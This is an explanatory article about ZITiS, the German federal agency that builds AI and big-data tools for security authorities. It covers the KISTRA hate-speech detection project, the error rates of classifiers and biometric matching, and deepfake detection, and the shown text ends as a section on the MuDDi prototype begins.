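# ZITiS: artificial intelligence and big-data analysis for German security authorities

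## What ZITiS is and why it took up data analysis, 2017 to 2021

The Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (Zentrale Stelle für Informationstechnik im Sicherheitsbereich, ZITiS) is a German federal agency in Munich that researches and develops technical tools for the country's security authorities. The Federal Ministry of the Interior founded it by decree on 6 April 2017. It works mainly for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), Germany's domestic intelligence service. ZITiS does not conduct investigations and may not seize phones or tap lines. Only an authority that has such powers may use its tools in a case.

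ZITiS says it is needed because criminals and terrorists misuse the technologies that protect everyone else's data, and because hardware and software change so fast that the authorities must keep updating their skills. Another reason was that knowledge of subjects such as 5G mobile networks was scattered across federal and state agencies, many of which faced the same technical problems, according to ZITiS's *Who we are*. The Bundesregierung's *Struktur und Tätigkeit der Zentralen Stelle für Informationstechnik im Sicherheitsbereich* (2018), the federal government's written answer to questions from Left party members of parliament, states that the BKA, the BfV and the Federal Police had already pooled some of this work in a joint research centre for telecommunications, and that ZITiS took over the centre's projects in 2017. The questioners described the new agency's job as breaking encryption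 and developing surveillance technology. They also noted that its president, Wilfried Karl, who still heads ZITiS, had been a senior official in the technical branch of the foreign intelligence service, the BND.

The agency has four technical fields. Digital forensics recovers and preserves evidence from phones, tablets and laptops. Lawful interception covers methods for legally monitoring telecommunications. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to read encrypted data without the key, and big-data analysis deals with collections too large and too mixed for people to read through. The fields overlap a good deal. Getting evidence from a locked phone takes both forensics and cryptanalysis, and the volume of data inside then calls for big-data analysis.

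Other bodies benefit indirectly. In 2018 the BND, the military counterintelligence service and the customs investigation office had guest status on the ZITiS advisory board, which gave them a share in the results. State police forces could obtain results through the BKA, and state intelligence offices through the BfV.

### From need to tool

Password search for seized devices is one of the few needs the federal government has named in public, and it illustrates how a tool comes about. An authority with a problem, such as the BKA when its investigators cannot open seized phones, reports the need. ZITiS then drafts an annual work programme with the BKA, the BfV and the Federal Police. The advisory board, which includes the heads of all four agencies or their deputies, decides what goes into the programme. Its decisions must be unanimous, according to the government, so any one of the authorities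 can keep a project out. The Interior Ministry approves the finished programme.

Research and development come next, though ZITiS does not build everything itself. In 2018 it planned to spend about 1.5 million euros on a ready-made product for examining standardised interfaces, and the ministry's procurement office was to handle the contract. Some of the longer-term research happens elsewhere. The Cyberagentur (2025), a federal agency that funds high-risk research on cybersecurity, counts ZITiS among the bodies whose practical needs shape its research questions.

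After development, ZITiS tests the tool and makes it available to the users. It describes this handover only in general terms and gives no acceptance criteria or minimum scores. Since 2022 it has rented a building in Dachau, outside Munich, where staff make prototypes and small batches. It also offers quality assurance for products already in use. Only the authority uses the tool in investigations. For example, BKA officers who have lawfully seized a phone run the password search on it, and they are responsible for the seizure and for what they do with the contents.

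The division between developer and user is therefore one of legal powers. The government concluded from this in 2018 that an agency without powers of intervention needs no founding statute, which critics dispute. The technical division is much less sharp, because the users decide what ZITiS works on and ZITiS continues to look after the quality of tools that investigators are using. A design choice made at ZITiS in Munich, such as how readily a program flags a message as suspicious, will affect every case in which an officer later relies on the program, even though nobody at ZITiS sees the case. It is hard to establish how far this happened with any particular early tool, because the government declined to describe the twelve projects then under way, apart from one to standardise the international exchange of interception data.

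### Staff and budget

ZITiS grew more slowly than the ministry had planned. The target was up to 400 posts by 2022, subject to annual budgets. In late November 2018 the agency had 150 posts but 62 staff, and another 34 applicants had passed selection. Twenty-eight of the staff were specialists in mathematics, computing, science or engineering. Of the 62, thirteen had previously worked for the BND and four for the armed forces.

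| Year | Posts in the budget | People in place | Money, in million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 150 | 62 (late November) | 8.0 for investment only |
| 2019 | 190 | 100 (April) | 36.7 in total (draft budget), including 10.9 for investment |
| 2020 | 245 | – | 53.6 for material resources |
| 2021 | 309 (planned) | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 250 (April) | – |
| 2026 | – | – | about 88 in total |
| 2027 | – | – | 103.6 in total (draft budget) |

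The sums do not all measure the same thing, and the 2020 figure in particular is not comparable with the totals. The two draft totals are comparable and show that the budget has nearly tripled in eight years. The latest figure comes from the draft the federal cabinet adopted in July 2026. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), an analysis by the digital industry's trade association, puts the increase over 2026 at 15.6 million euros, which implies a 2026 budget of about 88 million. None of these figures shows how much goes to data analysis.

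About 3.1 million of the 8 million euros in ZITiS's investment plan for 2018 went towards a high-performance computer, and another 2.15 million was planned for 2019. The authorities had given this machine their highest priority, and its main purpose was cryptanalysis.

### The data problem

Investigators and intelligence officers collect data in at least three ways, and the results are hard to combine. The police seize a phone or computer for a particular investigation, usually on a judge's order, and then hold years of chats, photographs and location records in whatever formats the apps use. Much of this data concerns people who have nothing to do with the case. Intercepted communications arrive as a stream, under an order that covers certain lines for a certain time, and the BfV intercepts under a different law from the police. Authorities can collect public data from social networks, forums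 and blogs without seizing a device or intercepting communications. But new material keeps appearing, and they still need a legal basis to store and analyse what identifiable people have written. A program that merges all three kinds of data must record where each item came from, because officers may be allowed to use a message in one investigation but not in another.

The criminologist Martin Thüne, who teaches at the police department of Thuringia's college of public administration, cites the Panama Papers as an example of the scale involved. The BKA examined these leaked records of offshore companies for evidence of tax offences. Thüne's *Anwendungsfelder und Potenziale algorithmenbasierter Polizeiarbeit* reports that the original data came to about 2.7 terabytes and more than 41 million source documents, of many types and in several languages, with less than 0.1 per cent in German. No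 team of detectives could have read them all, so the BKA developed its own software, partly with neural networks, which are programs that adjust a large number of internal weights until their outputs match the examples given to them. This work is not evidence of what ZITiS can do, but it is the kind of task for which the authorities wanted help. The intelligence services had the same difficulty and had started earlier. *Algorithmische Aufklärung*, a study by the think tank interface of how German services use automated analysis, reports that they have been expanding their capacity to analyse large volumes of data since 2014 at the latest.

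The big-data unit at ZITiS supports other specialists' work on seized devices and intercepted communications. Forensic and interception specialists extract or capture the material and rely on big-data expertise to handle the volume. The unit also helps cryptanalysts with difficult attacks that need high-performance computing. Its own field is public web data. Its head, Harald Klinke, describes the focus as artificial intelligence and open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning information gathered from publicly available sources. ZITiS offers the authorities data-science tools for evaluating such material, and expects AI to speed up analysis and find patterns and connections that matter for preventing or solving crimes. These are statements of purpose, with no product identified or measured result given.

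Big-data analysis, under its first head, Jochen Dahlke, was already one of ZITiS's four fields in 2018. But the needs that the government listed that year were in forensics and interception: password search, smartphone analysis and the analysis of internet traffic data. AI and OSINT were not on the list, though it was expressly incomplete, so some early work on AI may have been left out.

At the end of 2018 the federal government published a national AI strategy in which it committed to identifying suitable uses for the security authorities. Thüne quotes the passages on policing, which mention the fight against images of child abuse and "social media forensics", the use of social-network data to build profiles of people. The strategy came with about 3 billion euros across all fields for 2019 to 2025, and in 2020 the government announced an increase to 5 billion. ZITiS also joined KISTRA that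 year, a publicly funded research project on detecting online hate crime with AI. The strategy probably helped push the big-data unit towards AI, though the only evidence for this is the order of events.

### The anniversary article of 2021

In 2021 the big-data team described its field in an article for the agency's fourth anniversary, which Thüne summarises. As the volume of data grows, the team wrote, authorities depend more and more on fully or partly automated programs to sift the material and, even more, to evaluate it. These programs have to combine text, images, video and sound in a form that analysts can work with, and their results have to be robust. Users expect faster, more efficient and more flexible analysis, but they also need to be able to trust the process and follow how it reached a result.

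These demands partly conflict, and the team evidently knew that speed alone would not be enough. A neural network may sort images very well but give an officer little idea of why it picked a particular one, and a score alone is of little use to an investigator who has to justify a search to a judge.

Thüne accepts the team's account of the need but is more cautious about the state of the technology. He writes that technical advances in the preceding years had raised expectations that not every method could meet in practice, or not immediately. Some methods were still in basic research and others were only just becoming usable, which he finds unsurprising given how new some of the problems were. He is discussing algorithm-based policing as a whole, not assessing any ZITiS product. Still, his account implies that in 2021 descriptions of what such tools were meant to do were poor evidence of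 their actual capabilities. His chapter leaves most of the legal and ethical conflicts to other contributors to the same volume.

### How to measure a tool's errors

The robustness of a program's results depends on how often it errs and in which direction. Many of the tools in question are classifiers, programs that sort new items into categories after training on examples that people have already labelled (the training data). To build a classifier for threats, people first read several thousand posts and mark each one as a threat or as harmless. The program derives rules from these posts, and its developers check it on further labelled posts before applying it to posts that nobody has read. As Thüne points out, the machine learns from human experience. Mistakes and one-sided judgements in the labels can therefore pass into the program.

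Suppose a police unit has 1,000 forum posts, 50 of which are threats. The classifier flags 60 posts, and 40 of those are threats.

- *Recall* is the share of the items sought that the tool finds. Here it is 40 of 50, or 80 per cent, and ten threats go unnoticed.
- *Precision* is the share of the flagged items that are what the unit was looking for. Here it is 40 of 60, or about 67 per cent.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags. Here it is 20 of 950, or about 2.1 per cent.

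A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. A program that flagged nothing would classify 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly, or 95 per cent, but would be useless. Developers can usually raise recall by making the program flag posts more readily, but it then flags more harmless posts too.

Precision also depends on how rare the relevant material is, which matters a great deal when searching the open web. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, runs over 100,000 posts that again contain only 50 threats, it still finds 40 of them. But it also flags 2.1 per cent of the 99,950 harmless posts, or about 2,100. Fewer than two in every hundred flagged posts are therefore threats, and an officer has to read all the rest to find them.

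## KISTRA: detecting online hate crime with university partners, 2020 to 2023

KISTRA was a research project, led by ZITiS, on whether and how German police could use AI to find criminal hate speech online. The partners wanted software that would sort existing posts by whether they might break the law. They did not try to forecast who would commit an offence, although the project's full title translates as "use of AI for the early detection of crime". Several partners published final reports, so outsiders can learn much more about KISTRA than about the agency's internal projects.

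### Partners, money and dates

On 15 October 2019, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research invited proposals for research on AI in civil security. According to the ministry's *Approved projects from the call "Artificial Intelligence in Civil Security Research"*, politically motivated crime on the internet had risen significantly, and investigators needed tools to filter material in advance. The ministry put about 3 million euros into KISTRA, according to *Application of AI for early recognition of criminal offences*, an entry in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' collection of promising practices.

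The FRA entry, written before the project ended, gives the originally planned dates of July 2020 to June 2023. TU Berlin's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis* (2024), the university's final report to the ministry, records an extension to December 2023 without extra money.

Nine partners received funding. Munich Innovation Labs' *Abschlussbericht* (2024), the final report of the software company in the group, sets out who did what.

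| Partner | Task |
|---|---|
| ZITiS | Coordination; AI methods for large volumes of data |
| BKA | Representing the police users |
| University of Duisburg-Essen, later FernUniversität in Hagen | AI methods, alongside ZITiS |
| Munich Innovation Labs | Image classifier and software demonstrator |
| TU Darmstadt | Testing how well the models withstand attacks |
| RWTH Aachen University | Ethics, data protection and user tests |
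| TU Berlin | Police practice, organisational and ethical conditions |
| Ruhr-Universität Bochum | Legal conditions |
| LMU Munich | How people perceive and deal with political hate speech |

Other partners' reports list the University of Mainz as the partner for the legal work, but Bochum wrote the final legal report. Seven associated partners also took part, including three state criminal police offices, the Munich police and the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn.

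### The planned use falls away

The original plan depended on a change in the law. From February 2022, Germany's Network Enforcement Act obliged large social networks to report certain criminal posts to a new central office at the BKA, together with the username and, where possible, the IP address. The partners expected a very large number of reports and planned to use KISTRA's classifiers to rate each one for criminal relevance.

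This fell through for two reasons. The BKA needed software for the new office before the law took effect, and an outside firm built it, so KISTRA had to develop its system separately. Then, on 1 March 2022, the administrative court in Cologne ruled provisionally in favour of Google and Meta. EU law leaves the regulation of such companies to the country where they are based, in this case Ireland. As Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Abschlussbericht* (2024) explains, the authorities never applied the reporting duty, and the EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced it with a narrower one. Platforms must now report suspected offences that threaten someone's life or safety, which leaves out most incitement and insult.

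KISTRA turned instead to the BKA's state security department, whose officers search the internet for right-wing extremist crime. This setting was harder in at least one respect, because officers who search the open web start with far more harmless material. Under the old plan, a user would have complained about each post and a platform would have reviewed it before reporting it, so a fair share of the reported posts would probably have been criminal.

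Ruhr-Universität Bochum examined the legality of five possible uses and concluded that police could use the software to assess reported posts or large datasets they already held. They could not lawfully search for everything a particular person had written in hate speech cases. They could search by topic to prevent danger, but not to prosecute offences. The BKA's own powers to collect the data were unclear.

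### Labelling a post as criminal

A classifier for criminal posts needs examples that people have labelled correctly, and most people find this labelling difficult. For *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues asked public prosecutors to judge 156 invented hate posts under the German law on incitement. The prosecutors largely agreed with one another, while laypeople who had only the text of the law agreed very little. The study first appeared before KISTRA began, but the researchers worked at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn and the University of Duisburg-Essen, which both took part in the project.

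The researchers therefore split the legal question into whether a post attacks a protected group, or someone as a member of that group, and whether it incites hatred or violence. Only a post that meets both conditions counts as punishable. A call to shoot left-wingers, for example, incites violence but fails the first condition, because the EU minimum standard they applied, which is somewhat narrower than German law, protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or origin.

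Two laypeople then labelled 1,000 German posts in this way. Only about 39 were punishable, and 21 of those were invented. Among 425 real tweets that an earlier dataset had classed as abusive or insulting, under 1 per cent were punishable. A program trained on ordinary hate speech data would thus learn to find many posts that are unpleasant but legal.

Even with the smaller questions, the labels were not very reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the annotators and a lawyer was 0.33 to 0.43 on whether a post was punishable, and 0.52 to 0.70 on whether it attacked a protected group and whether it incited anything. A program trained directly on the final verdict gave discouraging results, and programs trained on the two simpler questions did better. Zufall and colleagues point out that the simpler questions also let a reader see which condition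 the program marked a post as meeting.

According to FRA, KISTRA's own text classifiers were meant to sort posts by criminal offence (including incitement to hatred), type of hate speech and topic. Neither TU Berlin nor Munich Innovation Labs reports how many posts the partners labelled, what kind of text model they trained or how many criminal posts it found. This is a serious gap, since text was the core of the project.

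The only component with published figures is an image classifier for swastikas. Munich Innovation Labs collected 1,024 images from the photo site Flickr and the BKA, and added 307 screenshots of social media posts without swastikas. Staff marked 2,873 instances of the symbol and noted whether the context was far-right, religious, anti-fascist or unclear, because displaying a swastika is not always a crime. They then trained Faster R-CNN, a standard object-recognition network pretrained on 120,000 everyday pictures.

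The classifier achieved an "area under the curve" of 0.75. This means that it gives a randomly chosen image that should trigger it a higher score than one that should not about three times out of four. Guessing would do so half the time. The result met the partners' target, which suggests that the target was modest. The company did not go on to other banned symbols, partly because it had too few training images.

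### Bias towards familiar targets

A text classifier can also work well for one group of victims and badly for another. In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) tested this with English posts. Three of the four researchers worked at ZITiS and the fourth at Hagen. Their scores show what ZITiS knew about the problem during the project, though they are not scores for the KISTRA tool.

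The team took posts about race, religion and sexual orientation from a public dataset that labelled each post normal, offensive or hateful. They trained a network on one subject and tested it on the others. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Random guessing among the three labels would score roughly a third. A network trained on posts about sexual orientation scored 0.42 on new posts on that subject but only 0.36 on posts about race. The average score over all combinations fell from 0.48 on the subject used in training to 0.45 on other subjects.

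They also tried to reduce the gap without labelling more posts. In the most successful method, the network predicted labels for unlabelled posts on the new subject, added its most confident predictions to the training data and trained again from scratch. This raised the average on the new subject to 0.50, but about half of the gain came simply from more examples and a better balance between the three labels.

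This kind of bias makes the police miss offences. Targets of hate change quickly, and Ludwig and colleagues cite the virologists who were attacked during the COVID-19 pandemic. A classifier trained on older material may miss threats against such people while still detecting threats against groups in its training data.

These networks were small by today's standards, and large language models capture the meaning of posts much better. But current systems still only partly make the distinctions that criminal law requires, according to *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a paper for a competition on detecting harmful German posts. One of the competition's tasks was to recognise insult and defamation as the German criminal code defines them.

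### What the officer saw

The partners began with a workshop where police users listed what they needed. The workshop produced 111 requirements, 53 of them high priority, including an explanation for each result. Munich Innovation Labs then built the demonstrator on INspectre, its existing platform for collecting and analysing social media data, and added the partners' classifiers.

An officer uses the program in a web browser. It collects posts, the classifiers assess them, and the officer can search, filter and sort the results. In the most cautious setting, the officer judges a post before seeing the software's result. The screen then shows only whether the two agree, and the officer may keep or change the decision. Coloured highlighting marks the words that most influenced the classifier.

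This order is meant to prevent sham checks, in which an officer approves whatever the software suggests. It can only partly do so, because the software saves time by sorting posts in advance, and an officer working through flagged posts already knows that the software found something in each of them. The company reports several rounds of user tests, but not how often officers changed their minds or whether they were right to.

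Under the rules Ruhr-Universität Bochum worked out, a person must also decide what happens next. In the original plan, an officer had to find a post punishable before asking the provider for the account holder's details. The lawyers recommended hiding the username and profile picture during the assessment, so that officers would need an extra step to see them. They also wanted the police to record whether officers followed the software's recommendations, in order to measure how far officers rely on it.

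### A worked example: one post in a hundred

The following figures are invented. Suppose the police run a classifier with 90 per cent recall over 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) are criminal. The table compares two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal posts flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Criminal posts missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
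| Harmless posts flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Posts for officers to read | 58,500 | 13,950 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 65% |

At one minute per post, officers would need 975 hours to check the flagged posts in the first case and about 233 in the second. Reading all million posts would take more than 16,000 hours, so even the weaker tool would save more than 15,000. But its users would reject more than five of every six flagged posts, and people who do this all day may start to accept or reject flags too readily.

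That check determines how many harmless posts lead to further inquiries. If officers wrongly confirmed one in fifty of the false alarms, 990 harmless posts would do so in the first case and 99 in the second. The people who wrote the other harmless posts would still be affected, because the police would have stored and analysed their posts, which German constitutional law treats as an interference with their rights.

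The better tool also loses its advantage if criminal posts are rarer. If 0.1 per cent of posts are criminal instead of 1 per cent, a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent again gives a precision of about 15 per cent. In the study by Zufall and colleagues, just under 1 per cent of tweets already classed as abusive or insulting were punishable. The share in an unfiltered sample of the web would presumably be even lower.

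### TU Berlin's conditions for police use

To account for this problem, one of TU Berlin's criteria for weighing a search project is that the rarer an offence is in the data, the more heavily possible harm to innocent people should count. The researchers had also learned at a workshop with the developers that the safeguards would have to allow for a higher error rate than they had assumed. The university does not give the rate.

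The team interviewed BKA officers, prosecutors and state police, held workshops and spent half a day watching internet investigators at the BKA's site in Meckenheim. Pandemic rules prevented a longer observation at the Berlin police, and the researchers call their analysis of police practice rudimentary. To gauge public opinion, they reused discussions from an earlier project instead of holding the eight focus groups they had planned. They drew their list of risks from this material, the literature and a workshop with four experts. Their account of what could go wrong is well argued, but it contains no measurements of bias in KISTRA's classifiers or of officers' behaviour.

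The resulting scheme has seven headings: effectiveness, human autonomy, civil liberties, fairness, transparency, accountability and the wellbeing of society. Some of its most useful points concern how software and officers affect each other. Biased training data can lead a classifier to single out certain groups as suspects or to overlook certain victims, and officers may gradually adopt its prejudices. An officer may also override a fair result because of a prejudiced gut feeling, so removing bias from the data would not be enough.

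Without an explanation of the software's result, an officer may not notice that it has misread a post. But seeing the explanation first may bias the officer's judgment, so TU Berlin suggested showing it only after the officer has decided. It also warned that staff under pressure to keep up with the software might only pretend to check its results. It advised planning each search around the number of posts that officers can examine properly, even if this means taking a sample.

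The university proposed dividing supervision among three bodies. A state testing office would check each classifier for accuracy and fairness before use, limit it to certain kinds of crime and repeat the tests as language changes. The officers' superiors would decide whether a particular search had a good enough reason and used suitable data. A separate unit inside the police would weigh the harm against the benefit and make sure human checks were genuine. All this requires fresh, well-labelled test data for every type of offence, and TU Berlin says where to get it is an unanswered question.

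### After the project

KISTRA ended with a demonstrator, and none of the final reports from Berlin, Bochum and Munich Innovation Labs describes its use in real investigations. TU Berlin's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz gegen Hasskriminalität im Internet* (2024), a press release issued eight months after the project ended, reports that the system saves considerable time, but gives no figures. In it, project leader Robert Pelzer says the necessary infrastructure and the quality of the models remain challenges. The new functions work inside INspectre, so they could reach police customers through that product without any announcement about KISTRA, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

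### Working with universities

ZITiS coordinated the research as lead partner but did not fund it. The universities received their grants from the research ministry, so they had some independence from ZITiS. Associated partners had a looser role. The University of Lübeck, for instance, contributed work on human-AI interaction and on how far people keep control of their decisions, according to Universität zu Lübeck's *KISTRA*. In commissioned research, by contrast, an agency pays for a particular result and the contract can restrict publication. The Cyberagentur's programmes are closer to this model, because the Cyberagentur pays others to study questions that are partly based on ZITiS's needs.

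Through KISTRA, ZITiS obtained legal and social research that a technical agency would struggle to produce itself, and its staff published with a university professor. The universities got money, publications and access to police officers whom outsiders rarely meet. That access was limited, since TU Berlin could record only some of its interviews and had to rely on notes for the rest.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with academic work, because other researchers need the data and results to check a finding. Zufall and colleagues released their dataset and models, and the ZITiS and Hagen team used public data, so anyone can repeat those experiments. KISTRA's final reports don't give outsiders enough to do the same for its text classifiers. Independent researchers would most want to test the limits of the police's systems. TU Berlin accepts that the police must keep some details secret, especially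 those limits, because offenders could exploit them. In return, it wants regular public reports.

Data protection law requires police to delete personal data they no longer need, but understanding later why a classifier made a mistake may require the posts it learned from. Openness alone would not resolve this conflict, and Ruhr-Universität Bochum concluded that parliament should settle it by law.

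## Speech, images and deepfakes: what the tools can establish, 2020 to 2026

Much of the material from seized phones and tapped lines is speech, photographs or video. Software can transcribe speech, compare voices, sort images and look for signs of forgery, but little is public about ZITiS's part in such work. It joined TENSOR, a European project on biometrics, the identification of people by physical or behavioural traits. It also studied deepfake detection, as the Bavarian interior ministry mentioned in 2025. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from other institutions and shows what the techniques can do in general.

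### The documented projects

TENSOR is meant to help police forces and forensic institutes extract, store and exchange biometric evidence across borders. Phonexia, a Czech maker of voice-recognition software, lists ZITiS among the partners, along with the biometrics company Idemia, the Austrian forensics firm T3K and Delft University of Technology. *Improving European investigation capabilities to fight terrorism and serious crime*, an announcement by the project's coordinator, Netcompany-Intrasoft, describes a three-year project with 20 partners from 15 countries. The second progress report, *Periodic Reporting for period 2* in the EU's research database CORDIS, covers 2024, so the project probably ran from early 2023 to about the end of 2025. It is unclear what ZITiS contributed, or whether any results reached the BKA or the Federal Police.

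The plan, as CORDIS describes it, covers faces, voices, gait and behaviour. Its aims include identifying the owner of a phone found at a crime scene and combining several traits when the evidence for each is incomplete. The partners also wanted to make biometric templates revocable. A template is the set of numbers that a program derives from a face or voice. People can't change their face if a template leaks, so an authority needs a way to cancel the stored template and derive a different one.

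The BKA also had its own projects. In May 2023 the federal government (Bundesregierung) sent parliament an overview of AI research and pilot projects, with their planned dates and costs. The following entries concern speech, images or digital forensics.

| Project | Purpose | Dates | Million euros | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuReK | Reading number plates in poor video | 2020–2023 | 0.8 | BKA |
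| iMARS | Countering manipulated images | 2020–2024 | 6.99 | BKA |
| Speech-to-text | Speech recognition | 2023 | 0.1 | BKA |
| SpeechTrust+ | Detecting synthetic and disguised voices | 2022–2024 | 0.99 | Research ministry |
| Carve-DL | AI in digital forensics | 2022–2025 | 1.67 | Research ministry |

The overview lists the ministry or authority responsible for each project, but not all the partners. These entries show that the BKA, one of ZITiS's main users, wanted such tools, but not whether ZITiS helped develop any of them. The government also withheld some projects on security grounds. In its next answer, the Bundesregierung (2024) conceded that it would surprise nobody that the intelligence services use AI for "image recognition", but declined to describe their methods and data.

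### From speech to text

Speech recognition saves investigators from having to listen to every call. The program estimates which words best fit the sounds, taking into account which words usually occur together, and another program can then translate the text. A further step, called diarisation, marks who speaks when in the transcript. Investigators can then search the transcript for a name or a place.

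Police in 40 countries named the volume of data as their main difficulty in breaking up criminal networks, according to Biometric Update's *EU program creates criminal network investigation platform with Phonexia voice biometrics*. This trade article describes Autocrime, an EU-funded platform that combines transcription in several languages with speaker identification, keyword detection and an analysis of who is connected with whom.

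The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number actually spoken. It counts every word equally. If a suspect says "I will not come" and the program drops the "not", the error rate for a call of 1,000 words rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the sentence now means the opposite. Translation can add errors that someone reading only the German text cannot detect. Investigators can use a transcript to find a passage, but before relying on that passage they still have to check the recording, with an interpreter if necessary.

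### Comparing voices

Voice comparison is meant to establish whether two recordings come from the same person. INTERPOL's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)* describes a project with 19 partners that ran from 2014 to 2018 and developed a program to identify speakers on intercepted phone lines and in social media.

In current systems, a neural network turns each recording into a vector, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it on recordings of known speakers until two recordings of one person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and recordings of different people produce vectors that point in different directions. The program then scores how similar two vectors x and y are, often with the cosine of the angle between them:

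similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and an unknown caller's voice gave (0.8, 0.6), suspect A's gave (0.6, 0.8) and suspect B's gave (0.96, −0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products. It is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for A and 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60 for B, so the caller sounds more like A.

A speaker-recognition score of 0.96 is meaningful only once testers know how often recordings of the same person, and of different people, reach such a score. It does not mean there is a 96 per cent probability that the caller is A. *Speaker recognition*, a web page by the German audio technology research institute Fraunhofer IDMT, presents a high score as the sign that the same two people are talking in three recordings. This is fine for a demonstration, but an investigator would also need the error rates.

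The program's error rates depend on the threshold above which it reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly reports as matches. In the following invented example, the police compare an unknown caller with 10,000 stored voices, one of which is the caller's.

| Threshold | False match rate | Missed match rate | Innocent people who match |
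|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2% | about 500 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 5% | about 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 15% | about 10 |

As with text classifiers, a stricter setting means fewer false alarms but more misses, and the right balance depends on the use. Someone who wants to find every call by one person on a tapped line can tolerate false matches, because listening to the calls will soon reveal them, but a false match in a database search can make an uninvolved person a suspect.

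How much a match proves also depends on what the police already know. At the strictest threshold in the example, a match is 850 times as likely if the two voices belong to the same person as if they do not (85 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent). But about ten innocent people in the database also match, so without other evidence each person matched has only about an 8 per cent chance of being the caller. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to two equally likely people, and the police tested one of them, a match would raise the probability that this person was the caller to about 99.9 per cent.

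All this assumes that the error rates hold for the recording in question. They may not if noise masks part of the voice or the recording contains only a few seconds of speech. The network may also confuse speakers of a dialect that was rare in its training data with one another, by treating features they all share as marks of one individual.

Some voices are also harder to compare than others. DIZH's *SAGE*, a project description from a research programme of Zurich's universities, lists children's and women's voices, poor sound and conversations between several people as the difficult conditions its voice models are meant to handle. The partners are developing the software for the canton's prosecutors and forensic institute, which must process large amounts of audio from telephone fraud. ZHAW's *SAGE*, the page of the university of applied sciences involved, gives the example of calls in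 which fraudsters pretend to be police officers.

An average error rate can hide such differences. If the program in the table had a false match rate of 0.1 per cent overall but 0.5 per cent for women, a search through 10,000 women's voices would produce about 50 false matches instead of ten. The police could set a higher threshold for women, but they would miss more of the women they are looking for. Improving the model would be better, but no one can tell whether that is necessary unless testers report results for each group.

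### Sorting images and faces

A program can sort seized photographs by face or by content. Sorting by content uses an object classifier, like the one for swastikas in KISTRA. Face recognition works much like voice comparison. The program finds each face, turns it into a vector and groups the pictures whose vectors are close together. An investigator can then look at every picture on a phone that shows the same person, without knowing who that person is.

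Identifying the person is a much bigger step, since it requires comparing the face with a database and raises the threshold problem again. A mistaken identification can lead to a search or an arrest, whereas sorting mistakes mostly waste time. Errors can be unequal with faces too, because a single threshold may produce more false matches among members of a group if the training data contained few of their faces.

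TENSOR's idea of combining traits can reduce false matches. If a face program and a voice program each wrongly match two different people 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, requiring both to match reduces the rate to 0.01 per cent. But the pair also misses more true matches, nearly 10 per cent if each program alone misses 5 per cent. The errors may well not be independent, either. Brothers may look and sound alike, and a video shot at night on a cheap phone is likely to have both a bad picture and bad sound.

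The BKA's SuReK project on number plates raises another difficulty, because superresolution enlarges a blurred image by adding detail that a network has learned to expect from other images. It can turn a smudge into a sharp but wrong letter. Police can use the result as a lead and check it against the vehicle register and the make of the car, but they should not treat it as a photograph of the plate.

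### How deepfake detection works

Voice and face comparison are of little use if the recording is forged. German research on detecting such forgeries predates the current deepfake generators. FAKE-ID, a publicly funded project that began around 2021, worked on detecting false and manipulated identities in video. It is unclear whether ZITiS took part.

Fraunhofer SIT (2024), a research institute for IT security, lists several ways to recognise an image generated from a text description. An examiner can look for visible mistakes, such as oddly shaped eyes. Software can look for statistical traces of the process that produced the image. A camera sensor leaves a characteristic pattern of noise, while a generator's computing steps may leave other regularities, often too fine for people to see. Some generators also add a digital watermark.

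Compression can also leave traces of editing in a photograph. If a forger pastes a face from one compressed image into another, the face and its surroundings may have lost different amounts of detail before the forger saved the result. When software compresses the whole picture again at various quality levels, the face can stand out as what forensic specialists call a compression ghost.

Most recent detectors are neural networks that learn which traces separate real images from fakes by training on large numbers of both. They work well on fakes from the generators in the training data. Their main weakness is that they may learn the quirks of those particular generators, or even an irrelevant difference such as image resolution, and then miss fakes from a new generator without those quirks. Uploading a fake to a social network can also help it escape detection, because the platform compresses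 the image again and may destroy the traces. Forgers with access to a detector can keep changing a fake until it passes.

Synthetic speech poses the same problem. According to Fraunhofer IDMT, SpeechTrust+ combined AI with audio forensics to develop detectors that would stay reliable over time. The institute is now working on a successor approach for public figures, whose voices are easy to copy because so many recordings exist. Its *PADSE* explains that existing methods look mainly for general features of synthetic speech and are increasingly reaching their limits. The new project is "person-centric", which presumably means it uses what is known about how a particular person speaks.

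People and programs also miss different things. *With AI against deepfakes*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), gives the example of a realistic portrait of a person with two earlobes on each side. Most people would notice this at once, but the AI has trouble detecting it. People are much less likely to notice a faint regularity in the noise.

### MuDDi, a prototype from 2026

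*Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis* (Jarvers, Bezzaoui and Fegert, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these methods. The system comes from MuDDi, a project of the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe with funding from Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation. The paper does not mention ZITiS, but the system's intended users include staff of security authorities.

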